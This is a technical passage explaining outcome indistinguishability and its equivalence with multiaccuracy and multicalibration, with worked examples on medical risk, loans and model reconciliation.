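Dwork and colleagues explain the levels with the example of a medical board that audits a program that estimates patients' chances of surviving five years under a given treatment. The board receives old patient files, each with an outcome that is either what happened to the patient or a random draw from the program's prediction. The program passes if the board cannot tell the two kinds of file apart.

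Under no-access OI, the board reads the record and the outcome but no predictions, so its distinguishers have the form $A(i,o_i)$. Under sample-access OI, it also reads the program's prediction for the patient in the file, so they have the form $A(i,o_i,\tilde p_i)$. The board can then detect the multiaccurate but badly calibrated predictor that gave 1 to a random half of the population and 0 to the rest when everyone's true probability was 1/2. If it answers 1 whenever the outcome agrees with the prediction, it answers 1 on every simulated file and on half of the real ones, an advantage of 1/2.

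Under oracle-access OI, the board may also query the program about patients who are not in the file. For example, it could ask how the prediction would change if the same patient were ten years older, then use the answer to choose its next question. The distinguishers have the form $A^{\tilde p}(i,o_i)$, where the superscript means that $A$ can query $\tilde p$. Under code-access OI, the board reads the program's full code. The distinguishers' allowed computation must then grow with the length of the code, because a longer program takes more steps to run even on a single patient.

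Each level includes the weaker ones. A board that sees predictions can ignore them, a board that can query the program can ask about the patient in the file, and a board with the code can run it instead of querying it. No-access OI is equivalent to multiaccuracy and sample-access OI to multicalibration, as the next section explains. A predictor that passes with oracle or code access can take far more computation. The constant 1/2 in the example above passes at every level, since a board learns nothing by querying a program that always returns 1/2 or by reading its one line of code.

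Oracle access is more powerful than sample access only because the questions can depend on the file. In what Dwork and colleagues call the lunchtime version, the board must ask all its questions before the file arrives and may keep only $t$ bits of notes. The name comes from a cryptographic attack in which an intruder can use a machine for a limited time. Dwork and colleagues replace each such distinguisher with $2^t$ sample-access distinguishers, one for every possible set of notes. With ten bits of notes there are 1,024 of these, and one has exactly the notes the board would have taken, so a predictor that passes all of them also passes the board.

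In practice, a board would read many files together. Suppose it reads 20 at once, and no distinguisher that reads one file has an advantage above 0.001. Replace the 20 real outcomes with simulated ones, one at a time. The total change in the board's probability of answering 1 is the sum of the changes at the 20 steps. If that total exceeded 0.02, the average change per step would exceed 0.001. A single-file distinguisher could then achieve an advantage above 0.001 by inserting its file at a random one of the 20 positions, filling the other positions itself, and running the board's procedure. This contradicts the assumption, so the board's advantage is at most 0.02. The distinguisher needs its own supply of real cases and must be able to query the predictor, which is why Dwork and colleagues state the result for oracle access. They add that distinguishers at the lower levels can instead have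 suitable outcomes and predictions built in.

### Distinguishers and forecasting tests

Writers on pseudorandomness often use "test" and "distinguisher" interchangeably, but the difference matters for forecasts. Forecasters want to pass a forecasting test as often as possible. Such a test is reasonable only if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities passes with high probability, whatever those probabilities are. Otherwise, failing would not be evidence of a bad forecast. A distinguisher outputs 0 or 1, and neither output is better. It must output 1 as often on outcomes sampled from the predictions as on Nature's outcomes, so outputting 1 too often is as bad as too rarely.

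Dwork and colleagues give the example of a distinguisher that compares two groups, $S$ and $T$. It estimates the share of people with outcome 1 in each group, $r_S$ and $r_T$, then answers 0 with probability $|r_S-r_T|$ and 1 otherwise. Suppose the outcome is repaying a loan, and that 80% of $S$ and 50% of $T$ repay. On real data the distinguisher answers 1 with probability 0.7. If a predictor gives everyone a probability of 0.65, the simulated groups repay at the same rate, and the distinguisher almost always answers 1. It therefore detects, with an advantage of 0.3, that the predictor misses a real difference between the groups. An answer of 1 is not a pass, so answering 1 more often on simulated data doesn't make the predictor better than Nature. The distinguisher also detects a predictor that exaggerates the difference. If the simulated rates were 90% and 40%, it would answer 1 with probability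 0.5, an advantage of 0.2.

The same procedure would be useless as a forecasting test. In a world where everyone in $S$ repays and nobody in $T$ does, it always outputs 0, so even a true forecaster would fail. Sandroni's theorem guarantees an ignorant forecaster only the lowest pass rate that a true forecaster would have in any world, which here is zero.

### Prediction indistinguishability

A stronger requirement, which Dwork and colleagues call prediction indistinguishability, compares the predictions with Nature's own probabilities. Each case has its real outcome, paired with either $p^*_i$ or $\tilde p_i$, and no distinguisher in the class may be able to tell which with an advantage greater than $\varepsilon$. Nobody could carry out this comparison, because nobody observes $p^*_i$. The requirement is too strong even as an ideal, as one simple distinguisher shows. Given an outcome $o$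 and a probability $p$, this distinguisher answers 0 with probability $|o-p|$ and 1 otherwise.

Suppose first that $p^*_i$ is 0 or 1 for everyone. The real outcome then always equals $p^*_i$, so the distinguisher outputs 1 every time it receives Nature's probabilities. When it receives the predictor's, it outputs 0 with probability $|p^*_i-\tilde p_i|$. The distinguisher's advantage is the average of $|p^*_i-\tilde p_i|$ over the population, so a predictor keeps it below 0.01 only if its average error is below 0.01. Predicting 1/2 for everyone, which passed at all four levels of OI, fails here with an advantage of 1/2.

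In general, each person contributes

$$(2p^*_i-1)(p^*_i-\tilde p_i)$$

to the gap. When $p^*_i$ is near 0 or 1, the first factor is near −1 or 1, and the distinguisher still measures the error almost fully. Dwork and colleagues prove that if Nature's probabilities are on average within $\tau$ of a function with only the values 0 and 1, then any predictor that passes has an average error of at most $4\tau+\varepsilon$. With $\tau=0.02$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this is 0.09. When $p^*_i$ is 1/2, the first factor is zero and the distinguisher learns nothing about the error.

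Recovering $p^*$ this accurately is usually impossible. If its values were random 0s and 1s, one would have to observe the outcomes of nearly all possible individuals. If they came from a pseudorandom function, whose values no efficient algorithm can distinguish from coin tosses, no feasible computation would find them.

For forecasting tests, however, the stronger demand adds almost nothing. Suppose that whenever outcomes are drawn from the probabilities a distinguisher receives, it outputs 1 with probability within $\varepsilon$ of a fixed number $q$, regardless of what those probabilities are. A test that true forecasters nearly always pass has this property with $q=1$. The distinguisher's probability of outputting 1 then differs by at most $2\varepsilon$ between Nature's probabilities with real outcomes and the predictor's probabilities with simulated outcomes. If $\tilde p$ satisfies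 sample-access OI, replacing the simulated outcomes with real ones changes this probability by at most another $\varepsilon$. The distinguisher can therefore tell $p^*$ from $\tilde p$ with an advantage of at most $3\varepsilon$. It only checks whether the outcomes fit the stated probabilities, and many different probabilities can fit.

### Wrong models and missing information

A predictor can pass the tests and still be wrong about everybody, as the constant predictor 1/2 is. Dwork and colleagues accept this and conclude that an efficient observer cannot expect to recover the exact laws behind the data from observation alone.

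If the class contained a distinguisher for every subset of individuals, answering 1 when the person belongs to the subset and has outcome 1, any predictor that passed would be nearly right. The people whose predictions are too high and those whose predictions are too low would each contribute at most $\varepsilon$ to the average absolute error, so the total would be at most $2\varepsilon$. But even with 30-bit records there are $2^{2^{30}}$ subsets, and recognising most of them takes an enormous circuit. OI is achievable because it leaves these distinguishers out. A predictor therefore passes only relative to a limit on computation, and someone with more computing power or a better algorithm may still refute it.

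More computing power does not help when the records lack the relevant facts, as with the lender whose records contain only each applicant's community. If half the applicants in every community have steady jobs, and only they repay, no distinguisher that reads only these records can find a fault in predicting 1/2 for everyone. But calling each applicant's employer would show who will repay.

Dwork and colleagues reply that the new facts can be added to the records, along with distinguishers that can read them, and the old predictor corrected until it passes again. This process must end, because every substantial correction moves the predictor measurably closer to $p^*$. Roth and colleagues answer a related objection, that a model of records describes only the average person with a given record and never the individual. They say that if a record omits a crucial detail about a person, the detail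 can be added, and that their guarantees would be numerically the same even if the record gave the position of every molecule in the person's body. Both replies explain how to use new facts once someone has collected them, but neither gives the lender a way to find out whether facts are missing, or which ones.

### When two passing models disagree

Suppose two predictors, $\tilde p$ and $\tilde q$, both satisfy OI, but one gives Alice a risk of 0.2 and the other 0.6. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) calls the general situation, in which equally well-supported models often disagree about individuals, the "reference class problem at scale". OI limits how many people can be in Alice's position, provided the class of distinguishers contains the right ones.

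Fix a size of disagreement $\eta$, and let $S$ be the set of people for whom $\tilde p_i-\tilde q_i\ge\eta$. Suppose the class contains the distinguisher that answers 1 exactly when the person is in $S$ and the outcome is 1. Write $\mathbf{1}_S(i)$ for the function that equals 1 on $S$ and 0 elsewhere. On real cases, this distinguisher answers 1 with probability $\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{1}_S(i)\,p^*_i]$, and on cases simulated from $\tilde p$ with probability $\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{1}_S(i)\,\tilde p_i]$. Since both predictors pass,

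$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{1}_S(i)(\tilde p_i-p^*_i)]\bigr|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad\bigl|\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{1}_S(i)(\tilde q_i-p^*_i)]\bigr|\le\varepsilon.$$

Both predictors are therefore close to Nature on $S$ in total, and so they are close to each other. But they differ by at least $\eta$ for every member of $S$, which gives

$$\eta\,\Pr[i\in S]\le\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{1}_S(i)(\tilde p_i-\tilde q_i)]\le2\varepsilon.$$

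The set $S$ contains at most a fraction $2\varepsilon/\eta$ of the population, which is 10% when $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\eta=0.2$. If the class contains the matching distinguisher, the same bound holds for the people to whom $\tilde q$ gives the higher risk. The models then differ by 0.2 or more for at most 20% of the population. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.001 lowers this to 2%.

However, $S$ depends on both predictors. To decide whether Alice belongs to it, a distinguisher has to compute both of her predictions, and the known general constructions produce predictors larger than the distinguishers they are built to pass. In the example with the two hidden halves, the constant 1/2 and Nature's predictor $p^*$ both pass, although they differ by 1/2 for every person. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\eta=0.5$, the bound would allow such a disagreement for only 4% of people in each direction, but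 it does not apply because no efficient distinguisher can recognise the two sets.

### Reconciling two models

Roth and colleagues get around this problem by using the disagreement to choose the group to test. Suppose two parties accept the same data, and their models differ by more than 0.2 on 10% of patients. Then one of the models must be higher by more than 0.2 on a group containing at least 5% of all patients. The average predictions for this group might be 0.52 and 0.30. The parties measure the actual rate in the group, and since it cannot be close to both numbers, at least one model must be off by more than 0.1.

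If the measured rate is 0.32, the parties subtract 0.20 from the first model's predictions on this set. Correcting a model's average on a group in this way reduces its squared error by exactly the group's share of the population times the square of the correction, here 0.05 × 0.2² = 0.002. The parties then compare the models again and repeat the procedure, which Roth and colleagues call Reconcile.

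Let $\eta$ be the size of disagreement that matters and $\beta$ the share of the population on which the parties will tolerate it. Every round lowers one model's squared error by at least $\beta\eta^2/16$, after allowing for some rounding of the corrections. The squared error cannot fall below zero, so the number of rounds is at most

$$\bigl(B_1+B_2\bigr)\cdot\frac{16}{\beta\eta^2},$$

where $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the initial squared errors. With both errors at 0.2, $\beta=0.1$ and $\eta=0.2$, the limit is 1,600 rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the procedure needs about $1/(\beta^3\eta^2)$ fresh cases, or 25,000 in this example. Estimating the rate in just one group of that size takes about 250. Neither number depends on how complicated the models or the records are.

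This result is a strong argument against treating a disagreement between two models as unresolvable. As Roth and colleagues stress, it guarantees that the models will agree, but not that they will be correct. Two forecasters who both always predict 1/2 already agree, even if 1/2 is wrong. The result also requires the parties to agree on the data, so it would not by itself settle the disagreements among the 59,400 tumour models of Barreñada and colleagues, which came from different hospitals and used different definitions of the measurements.

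Roth and colleagues think that equally accurate models usually disagree because data scientists search within a fixed family, such as decision trees of limited depth. Reconcile can produce models outside that family. Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues first implemented it in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) and ran it on five public datasets, including records of criminal reoffending, income and credit. They trained pairs of models with similar accuracy but different predictions, and Reconcile quickly made the predictions almost identical. They also combined many models by reconciling them one after another. If one model predicts well for a sufficiently large minority group, the combined model keeps that accuracy even when all the others do badly there, which simple averaging does not guarantee.

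Almost identical predictions can still lead to different treatment. If doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk above 0.35, for example, a prediction of 0.36 leads to treatment and one of 0.34 does not. *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (2024) gives simple settings in which reconciled models recommend different actions for many people.

Roth and colleagues also discuss an objection on behalf of a man they call Kasey. Two reconciled models agree to within one percentage point for 99% of people, but Kasey belongs to the other 1%, so he may see no reason to care that they agree about almost everyone else. Roth and colleagues concede that they can say nothing about his true probability. But since few people are in his position, an institution can feasibly send these cases to a panel of experts, or use whichever prediction favours the person. That is a sensible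 policy for the institution and may well help Kasey, though his true probability remains unknown.

### Does one person have a probability?

Physicians knew about this problem before machine learning made it common. Stern's *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) reviewed evidence that valid methods can assign very different risks to the same patient when they use different risk factors. Stern concluded that there is no unique way to distribute risk among the people in a population.

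Dawid explains why such methods can all be valid. Suppose one forecaster knows only which past days had rain, and another also knows the temperature and wind speed. If both use their information correctly, the second forecaster's predictions will vary on the days when the first says 40%, but will average 40%. Individual risk therefore depends on the information used. Someone who believes that everything is determined in advance can still give a probability of 40%, as long as the determining facts are unavailable.

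Dawid thinks the reference class problem prevents us from defining an individual's risk as the frequency in a group of similar people. He starts instead with forecasts for individuals and requires them to be calibrated on every subset of cases that one could select using the available information. If two forecasters use the same information and satisfy this requirement, their forecasts must converge as the number of cases grows. Group frequencies alone therefore come close to determining individual risks. But the requirement does not determine any one person's risk, because the forecasts for a finite number of people can change without violating it. Oakes's proof also implies that no method can guarantee forecasts that satisfy the requirement.

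Dawid concludes that objective individual risks do not exist, but he still sees a use for individual probabilities. His example is Cain, a prisoner who is up for parole. An assessor who has studied Cain states a probability that he will commit a violent act within two years. Others have little reason to care about this personal opinion until they check the assessor's record on many prisoners. If that record passes a suitable set of tests, they can have "some limited confidence" in the probability for Cain. A law might restrict assessors to a few characteristics, because forecasts based on less detail are easier to get right on average, though they are less informative about each prisoner.

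One can accept OI and agree with Dawid, because the definition refers only to the distribution of real cases. Dwork and colleagues describe Nature's choice of a probability for each person as an abstraction that helps with proofs, and they assume only that $p^*$ is a valid conditional probability.

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, criticises a common gloss on calibration within groups, that it makes a score mean the same thing whoever receives it. In Hu's example, an algorithm gives a score of 8, read as a risk of 0.8, to people in eight equally large groups:

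| Race | Age | Risk among men | Risk among women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 35 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Black | 20 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| White | 35 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| White | 20 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The score is calibrated for each race, each age and each combination of the two. Emily is a white woman aged 20. Among people with her score, the risk is 80% for white people, 80% for 20-year-olds, 67.5% for women and 70% for white women aged 20. Calibration by race and age does not determine which figure applies to her. Hu argues that calibration could determine this only if the groups included the right reference class for every person.

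A distinguisher that answers 1 for women with the outcome would detect the fault in this algorithm, with an advantage of 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.675) = 0.0625. Correcting the predictions for all eight groups would give Emily 0.7, but Hu's objection would remain, because another relevant fact about her, such as a disability, could change the number again. Replying to Roth and colleagues, Hu grants that calibration on more groups may make individual predictions more accurate, but denies that this gives the scores a common meaning. Hu seems to be right, and OI does not contradict the point, since passing shows only that no distinguisher in the class can detect a fault in the predictions taken together.

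Höltgen, in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, sees no problem to solve. He argues that every probability comes from a method that selects some features of a situation and then turns them into a number. Choosing a reference class does not determine the number, because two mortality tables can give different probabilities for the same class. He concludes that people should choose a method they expect to be calibrated on the sets of events they care about. For example, an insurer with 1,000 identical policies needs the predicted probabilities to add up to the number of deaths, but does not need to know who will die.

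Höltgen's argument about insurers extends in part to Emily. If several methods are each calibrated on their own events, then most large selections from their combined predictions are approximately calibrated too. Someone who relies on such forecasts for many decisions over the years, about rain, investments and minor illnesses, can expect them to be right on average even if none of them is the true probability of its event. The argument gives Emily much less reason to rely on a forecast for one decision that matters far more to her than all the others, because gains and losses elsewhere cannot make up for it.

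## The equivalence with multicalibration

Dwork and colleagues prove that no-access OI is equivalent to multiaccuracy and that sample-access OI is equivalent to multicalibration. They turn every group of people into a distinguisher and every distinguisher into a few groups, and then relate the distinguisher's advantage to the prediction errors in the groups. Their 2020 proofs cover outcomes of 0 and 1, and an extension to more general outcomes followed in 2022, according to *Defensive Generation* (2026).

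Most of the examples use an invented population with four equally common types of patient. In this population, smoking greatly raises men's risk of death but does not affect women's.

| Type of patient | Share | True risk | Constant predictor | Smoking predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men who smoke | 25% | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Women who smoke | 25% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Women who do not smoke | 25% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
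| Men who do not smoke | 25% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The constant predictor gives everybody the overall death rate. The smoking predictor gives smokers and non-smokers the true average for their group.

### No-access OI and multiaccuracy

Take a person $i$ whose outcome is 1 with probability $p$. A distinguisher $A$ that reads only the record and the outcome answers 1 with probability

$$p\,A(i,1)+(1-p)\,A(i,0)=A(i,0)+p\,\bigl(A(i,1)-A(i,0)\bigr).$$

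On real cases $p$ is $p^*_i$, and on simulated cases it is $\tilde p_i$. Subtracting one from the other and averaging over the population gives

$$\Pr[A(i,o^*_i)=1]-\Pr[A(i,\tilde o_i)=1]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(p^*_i-\tilde p_i)\,(A(i,1)-A(i,0))\bigr].$$

The last factor is 1 for people on whom $A$ answers 1 exactly when the outcome is 1, and −1 for people on whom it answers 1 exactly when the outcome is 0. It is 0 for everybody else, because the outcome does not affect the answer for them. The advantage therefore depends only on the prediction errors for people whose outcome affects $A$'s answer.

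To get from OI to multiaccuracy, let $S$ be a group, and let $A_S$ answer 1 when the person is in $S$ and the outcome is 1. The last factor is then 1 for members of $S$ and 0 for everyone else, so

$$\text{advantage of }A_S=\Pr[i\in S]\cdot\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[p^*_i\mid i\in S]-\mathbb{E}[\tilde p_i\mid i\in S]\,\bigr|.$$

The advantage is the group's share of the population times the average error within the group. Smokers are half the population. Their average true risk is 0.7 and the constant predictor gives them 0.5, so the error is 0.2 and the advantage is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. We can check this directly, since the distinguisher answers 1 with probability 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.35 on a random real case and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on a random simulated case, a difference of 0.10.

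A large error on a small group produces only a small advantage. If a group makes up 5% of the population and the predictions for it are off by 0.1 on average, the advantage is 0.005. To guarantee multiaccuracy with tolerance $\alpha$, we therefore need OI with tolerance $\alpha\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is a lower bound on the share of every group in the collection. The theorem as printed in the 2020 paper reverses the inequality for $\gamma$, but its proof uses $\gamma$ as a lower bound.

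For the opposite direction, start with any distinguisher $A$ that does not toss coins, and collect the people it accepts with each outcome:

$$S_{A,1}=\{i: A(i,1)=1\},\qquad S_{A,0}=\{i: A(i,0)=1\}.$$

The distinguisher answers 1 exactly when the person is in $S_{A,1}$ and the outcome is 1, or the person is in $S_{A,0}$ and the outcome is 0. The probability of the first event differs between real and simulated cases by the share of $S_{A,1}$ times the average error there. The same holds for the second event and $S_{A,0}$, since a predictor that overstates the rate of outcome 1 by 0.2 understates the rate of outcome 0 by 0.2. The advantage is therefore at most the sum of the two average errors. If both sets are in the collection and the predictor is multiaccurate with tolerance $\varepsilon/2$, no distinguisher has an advantage above $\varepsilon$.

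Consider a distinguisher that outputs 1 for smokers who die and non-smokers who survive. The set $S_{A,1}$ is then the smokers, and $S_{A,0}$ is the non-smokers. Against the constant predictor, the distinguisher outputs 1 on 70% of real cases and 50% of simulated ones, an advantage of 0.20. Each group contributes 0.5 × 0.2 to this advantage, which is its share of the population times the predictor's error on it. The general bound is 0.40 because it does not weight the errors by the groups' shares.

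We can avoid losing the factor of two. People in both sets contribute nothing to the advantage, because $A$ answers 1 whatever their outcome. Removing them leaves two disjoint sets whose shares add up to at most 1, so an error of at most $\varepsilon$ in each gives an advantage of at most $\varepsilon$.

Dwork, Lin and colleagues (2023) point out in *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* that cryptographers had studied the no-access condition in a different form. Suppose a device holds a secret and leaks one bit that depends on it. The leak poses no threat to secrecy if a simple program that sees the secret can produce fake bits that no distinguisher can tell from the real ones, even if the distinguisher also sees the secret. The secret corresponds to the person's record, the leaked bit to the outcome, and the program to the predictor. Methods for constructing such programs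 closely resemble the known algorithm for multiaccuracy.

### What the prediction adds

Multiaccuracy and no-access OI can miss the same errors. When everyone's true risk is 1/2, both accept the earlier predictor that assigns a risk of 1 to a random half of the people and 0 to the other half, as long as no distinguisher in the class can determine from the records who received which.

A distinguisher that also receives the prediction can output 1 when the prediction and the outcome are both 1. Half of the people have a prediction of 1. Half of those people die in the real data, so the distinguisher outputs 1 on 1/4 of real cases. All of them die in the simulated data, so it outputs 1 on 1/2 of simulated cases, and its advantage is 1/4.

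The people with a prediction of 1 have an average error of 1/2. A distinguisher that can't see the predictions would have to compute the predictor's rule to find out who is in this group.

This suggests how to extend the proof. For a fixed predictor, multicalibration is the same as multiaccuracy on the slices of the groups. A distinguisher with access to the prediction can check whether a person is in a slice of a group $S$ almost as easily as whether the person is in $S$.

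To tell real outcomes from those simulated with the smoking predictor, a distinguisher has to combine the record with the prediction. The predictor is calibrated, because 70% of the people with a prediction of 0.7 die and 30% of those with 0.3 do. A distinguisher that reads only predictions and outcomes therefore has no advantage against it. The predictor is also right on average for smokers, non-smokers, men and women. For example, half of the men and half of the women die, and the average prediction for each group is 0.5. But among people with a prediction of 0.7, 90% of the men die and only 50% of the women. Men with a prediction of 0.7 are a quarter of the population, so a distinguisher that answers 1 when such a man dies does so in 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 of real cases and 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175 of simulated ones, an advantage of 0.05.

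Some useful distinguishers never combine the two in this way. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Gopalan, Hu and colleagues, 2023) studies distinguishers that compute a benchmark rule's loss minus the loss from acting on the prediction. The first loss depends on the record and the outcome, and the second on the prediction and the outcome. The advantage is then at most the sum of a multiaccuracy error and a calibration error, so a predictor that satisfies both conditions passes. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) proves a converse: under mild conditions on the losses and benchmark rules, every predictor that passes must satisfy forms of both. These distinguishers thus correspond to a weaker condition than multicalibration, one that the smoking predictor can meet for suitable groups.

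### From sample-access OI to multicalibration

The proof for multicalibration first rounds the predictions, because otherwise a predictor could give everybody a slightly different number and every slice would contain one person. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 into $m$ bins of equal width and replaces each prediction with the midpoint of its bin. With $m=5$, the possible predictions are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Rounding changes a prediction by at most $1/(2m)$, which is 0.1 in this example. The theorem applies to the rounded predictor, which $\tilde p$ denotes from here on.

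The definition given earlier ignores a slice if it contains less than an $\alpha/m_S$ fraction of its group, where $m_S$ is the number of different predictions within the group. The proof of the equivalence instead uses the threshold $\alpha/m$ for every group. Since $m_S$ is at most $m$, this makes the condition slightly stricter. The two versions agree for groups in which all $m$ predictions occur.

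For each group $S$ and each midpoint $u$, define a distinguisher that reads a record $i$, an outcome $b$ and a prediction $v$:

$$A_{S,u}(i,b,v)=1\quad\text{if } i\in S,\; b=1 \text{ and } |v-u|\le \tfrac{1}{2m},\quad\text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Since the midpoints are $1/m$ apart, the last condition holds for a rounded prediction only when it equals $u$. The calculation from the multiaccuracy proof then applies to the slice instead of the group:

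$$\text{advantage of }A_{S,u}=\Pr[i\in S,\ \tilde p_i=u]\cdot\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[p^*_i\mid i\in S,\ \tilde p_i=u]-u\,\bigr|.$$

Now suppose that the predictor satisfies sample-access OI with tolerance $\alpha^2\gamma/m$ for all these distinguishers. A slice that counts contains at least a fraction $\alpha/m$ of its group, and the group contains at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the population. The slice is therefore at least $\alpha\gamma/m$ of the population. Dividing the advantage by the size of the slice gives

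$$\text{error in the slice}\le\frac{\alpha^2\gamma/m}{\alpha\gamma/m}=\alpha,$$

which is multicalibration with tolerance $\alpha$.

Even modest goals require a tiny tolerance. Take $\alpha=0.1$, ten bins and groups that each make up at least 5% of the population. The smallest slice that counts is 1% of the smallest group, or one person in 2,000 in the whole population. If the predictions for these people are off by 0.1, the advantage is 0.0005 × 0.1 = 0.00005. We therefore need OI with a tolerance of 0.00005, which means that the number of times a distinguisher answers 1 may differ by at most five, on average, between 100,000 simulated cases and 100,000 real ones.

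We cannot relax this tolerance while using the same distinguishers. Suppose a predictor is exactly right except on one such slice, where it is wrong by 0.11. It is not multicalibrated with tolerance 0.1, but none of the distinguishers has an advantage above 0.000055.

### From multicalibration to sample-access OI

The proof in the other direction begins with a class of distinguishers and constructs the groups. For each distinguisher $A$, each outcome $b$ and each midpoint $u$, let

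$$S_{A,b,u}=\{i: A(i,b,u)=1\}.$$

This set contains everyone whom $A$ would accept if their outcome were $b$ and their prediction were $u$. The set must not depend on the predictor, so it includes people whose actual prediction is not $u$. We can therefore write down the whole collection of sets before choosing a predictor.

For example, a distinguisher might output 1 for men who died after a prediction above 1/2 or survived after a prediction below 1/2. For $u=0.7$, it accepts men with outcome 1 and nobody with outcome 0, so $S_{A,1,0.7}$ is the set of all men and $S_{A,0,0.7}$ is empty. For $u=0.3$, the two sets are swapped. If the distinguisher's output depended only on predictions and outcomes, each of its sets would contain either everybody or nobody. Multicalibration on those sets is ordinary calibration, so calibration is enough to pass distinguishers that have no access to the record.

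Everyone has exactly one prediction, so we can add up the contributions of the slices. The advantage of $A$ is at most

$$\sum_{b}\sum_{u}\Pr[i\in S_{A,b,u},\ \tilde p_i=u]\cdot\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[p^*_i\mid i\in S_{A,b,u},\ \tilde p_i=u]-u\,\bigr|.$$

For the smoking predictor and the distinguisher that looks at men, two slices contribute. Men who smoke have a predicted risk of 0.7 and a true risk of 0.9, and men who do not smoke have a predicted risk of 0.3 and a true risk of 0.1. Each slice contributes 0.25 × 0.2, so the advantage is 0.10. Counting directly gives the same result, because the distinguisher outputs 1 on 45% of real cases and 35% of simulated ones.

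Now suppose the predictor is multicalibrated with tolerance $\alpha$ for all the sets $S_{A,b,u}$. Dwork and colleagues split the sum into large slices, which contain at least a fraction $\alpha/m$ of their set, and small slices, which contain less.

Multicalibration limits the error in each large slice to $\alpha$. For each outcome $b$, the slices for different values of $u$ do not overlap, so their shares of the population add up to at most 1. The large slices therefore contribute at most $\alpha$ for each outcome, or $2\alpha$ in total.

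Multicalibration does not restrict the error in a small slice, so it could be as large as 1. But each small slice contains less than a fraction $\alpha/m$ of the population, and there are at most $m$ of them for each outcome, so together they contribute at most $\alpha$ for each outcome, or again $2\alpha$ in total.

The advantage is therefore at most $4\alpha$, so multicalibration with tolerance $\varepsilon/4$ gives sample-access OI with tolerance $\varepsilon$. For example, multicalibration with tolerance 0.01 keeps every advantage at or below 0.04.

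Removing people whom $A$ accepts regardless of outcome helps here too, because it replaces the two sets for each $u$ with two disjoint sets. The large slices then contribute at most $\alpha$ in total, as do the small ones, so a tolerance of $\varepsilon/2$ is enough.

The split also shows why the proof needs the threshold $\alpha/m$. The sets $S_{A,b,u}$ can differ considerably with $u$, and some may contain people with only two or three different predictions. With a threshold of $\alpha/m_S$ instead, the definition would ignore larger slices in those sets, and the ignored slices from many sets could add up to more than $\alpha$.

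### How much accuracy each direction loses

Multicalibration converts to OI at little cost, while OI converts to multicalibration at a heavy one:

| Starting point | Result | For α = 0.1, γ = 0.05 and m = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Multicalibration with tolerance α | Sample-access OI with tolerance 4α | 0.1 gives 0.4 |
| Sample-access OI with tolerance α²γ/m | Multicalibration with tolerance α | 0.00005 gives 0.1 |

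OI at 0.00005 converts to multicalibration at 0.1, and converting back guarantees only that no advantage exceeds 0.4. The predictor is the same throughout, but the guarantee weakens because multicalibration at 0.1 permits many predictors that OI at 0.00005 rules out.

The gap arises because OI weights an error by the number of people it affects, while multicalibration applies the same tolerance to every slice that counts, whether it contains one person in four or one in 2,000. The uniform tolerance protects members of small groups. Dwork and colleagues chose it deliberately, because random numbers can meet a size-weighted tolerance when each slice is judged alone.

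Much of the gap disappears if the definition of multicalibration also weights errors by size and adds them up over all the slices. Gopalan, Hu and colleagues use such a definition. For a group $S$ it requires that

$$\sum_{u}\Pr[i\in S,\ \tilde p_i=u]\cdot\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[p^*_i\mid i\in S,\ \tilde p_i=u]-u\,\bigr|\le\alpha.$$

A single distinguisher can have this sum as its advantage. In slices of $S$ where the predictions are too low on average, it answers 1 when the outcome is 1. In slices where they are too high, it answers 1 when the outcome is 0. The errors from different slices then add up instead of cancelling. The distinguisher for men worked this way, and its advantage of 0.10 equals the sum for men, 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.2.

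We do not know in advance which predictions will be too high, so the class must include a distinguisher for every possible pattern. With ten bins there are $2^{10}=1{,}024$ patterns per group, and each distinguisher needs only a table with ten entries. OI for this larger class with tolerance $\alpha$ is equivalent to the summed version of multicalibration with the same tolerance.

Dwork, Lin and colleagues go a step further and make indistinguishability the definition of multicalibration. Let $c(i)$ be 1 if person $i$ is in the group and 0 otherwise. They call a predictor multicalibrated if, for every group in the collection, the triples

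$$(c(i),\,o^*_i,\,\tilde p_i)\quad\text{and}\quad(c(i),\,\tilde o_i,\,\tilde p_i)$$

are within statistical distance $\varepsilon$ of each other. This means that no test of the triple has an advantage above $\varepsilon$, however much computation it uses. The test learns nothing about the person except whether they belong to the group, so unlimited computation does not help it recover the rest of the record. Gopalan and Hu use the same triples to describe the equivalence in their survey.

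For the smoking predictor and the group of men, the statistical distance is 0.20. Men contribute 0.10, as before, and women contribute another 0.10 because their errors are the same size as the men's but have the opposite sign. The women count because the test's input also identifies people outside the group.

Dwork, Lin and colleagues also calculate how their definition converts to the original one, which limits the error within each slice but exempts up to a fraction $\alpha$ of each group. If the collection contains the complement of every group, a tolerance of $\alpha$ in the original definition gives $4\alpha$ in theirs. A tolerance of $\varepsilon$ in their definition gives $\varepsilon^{1/3}$ in the original, so reaching 0.1 in the original requires 0.001 in theirs. In this example, the original definition ignores groups that make up less than 10% of the population.

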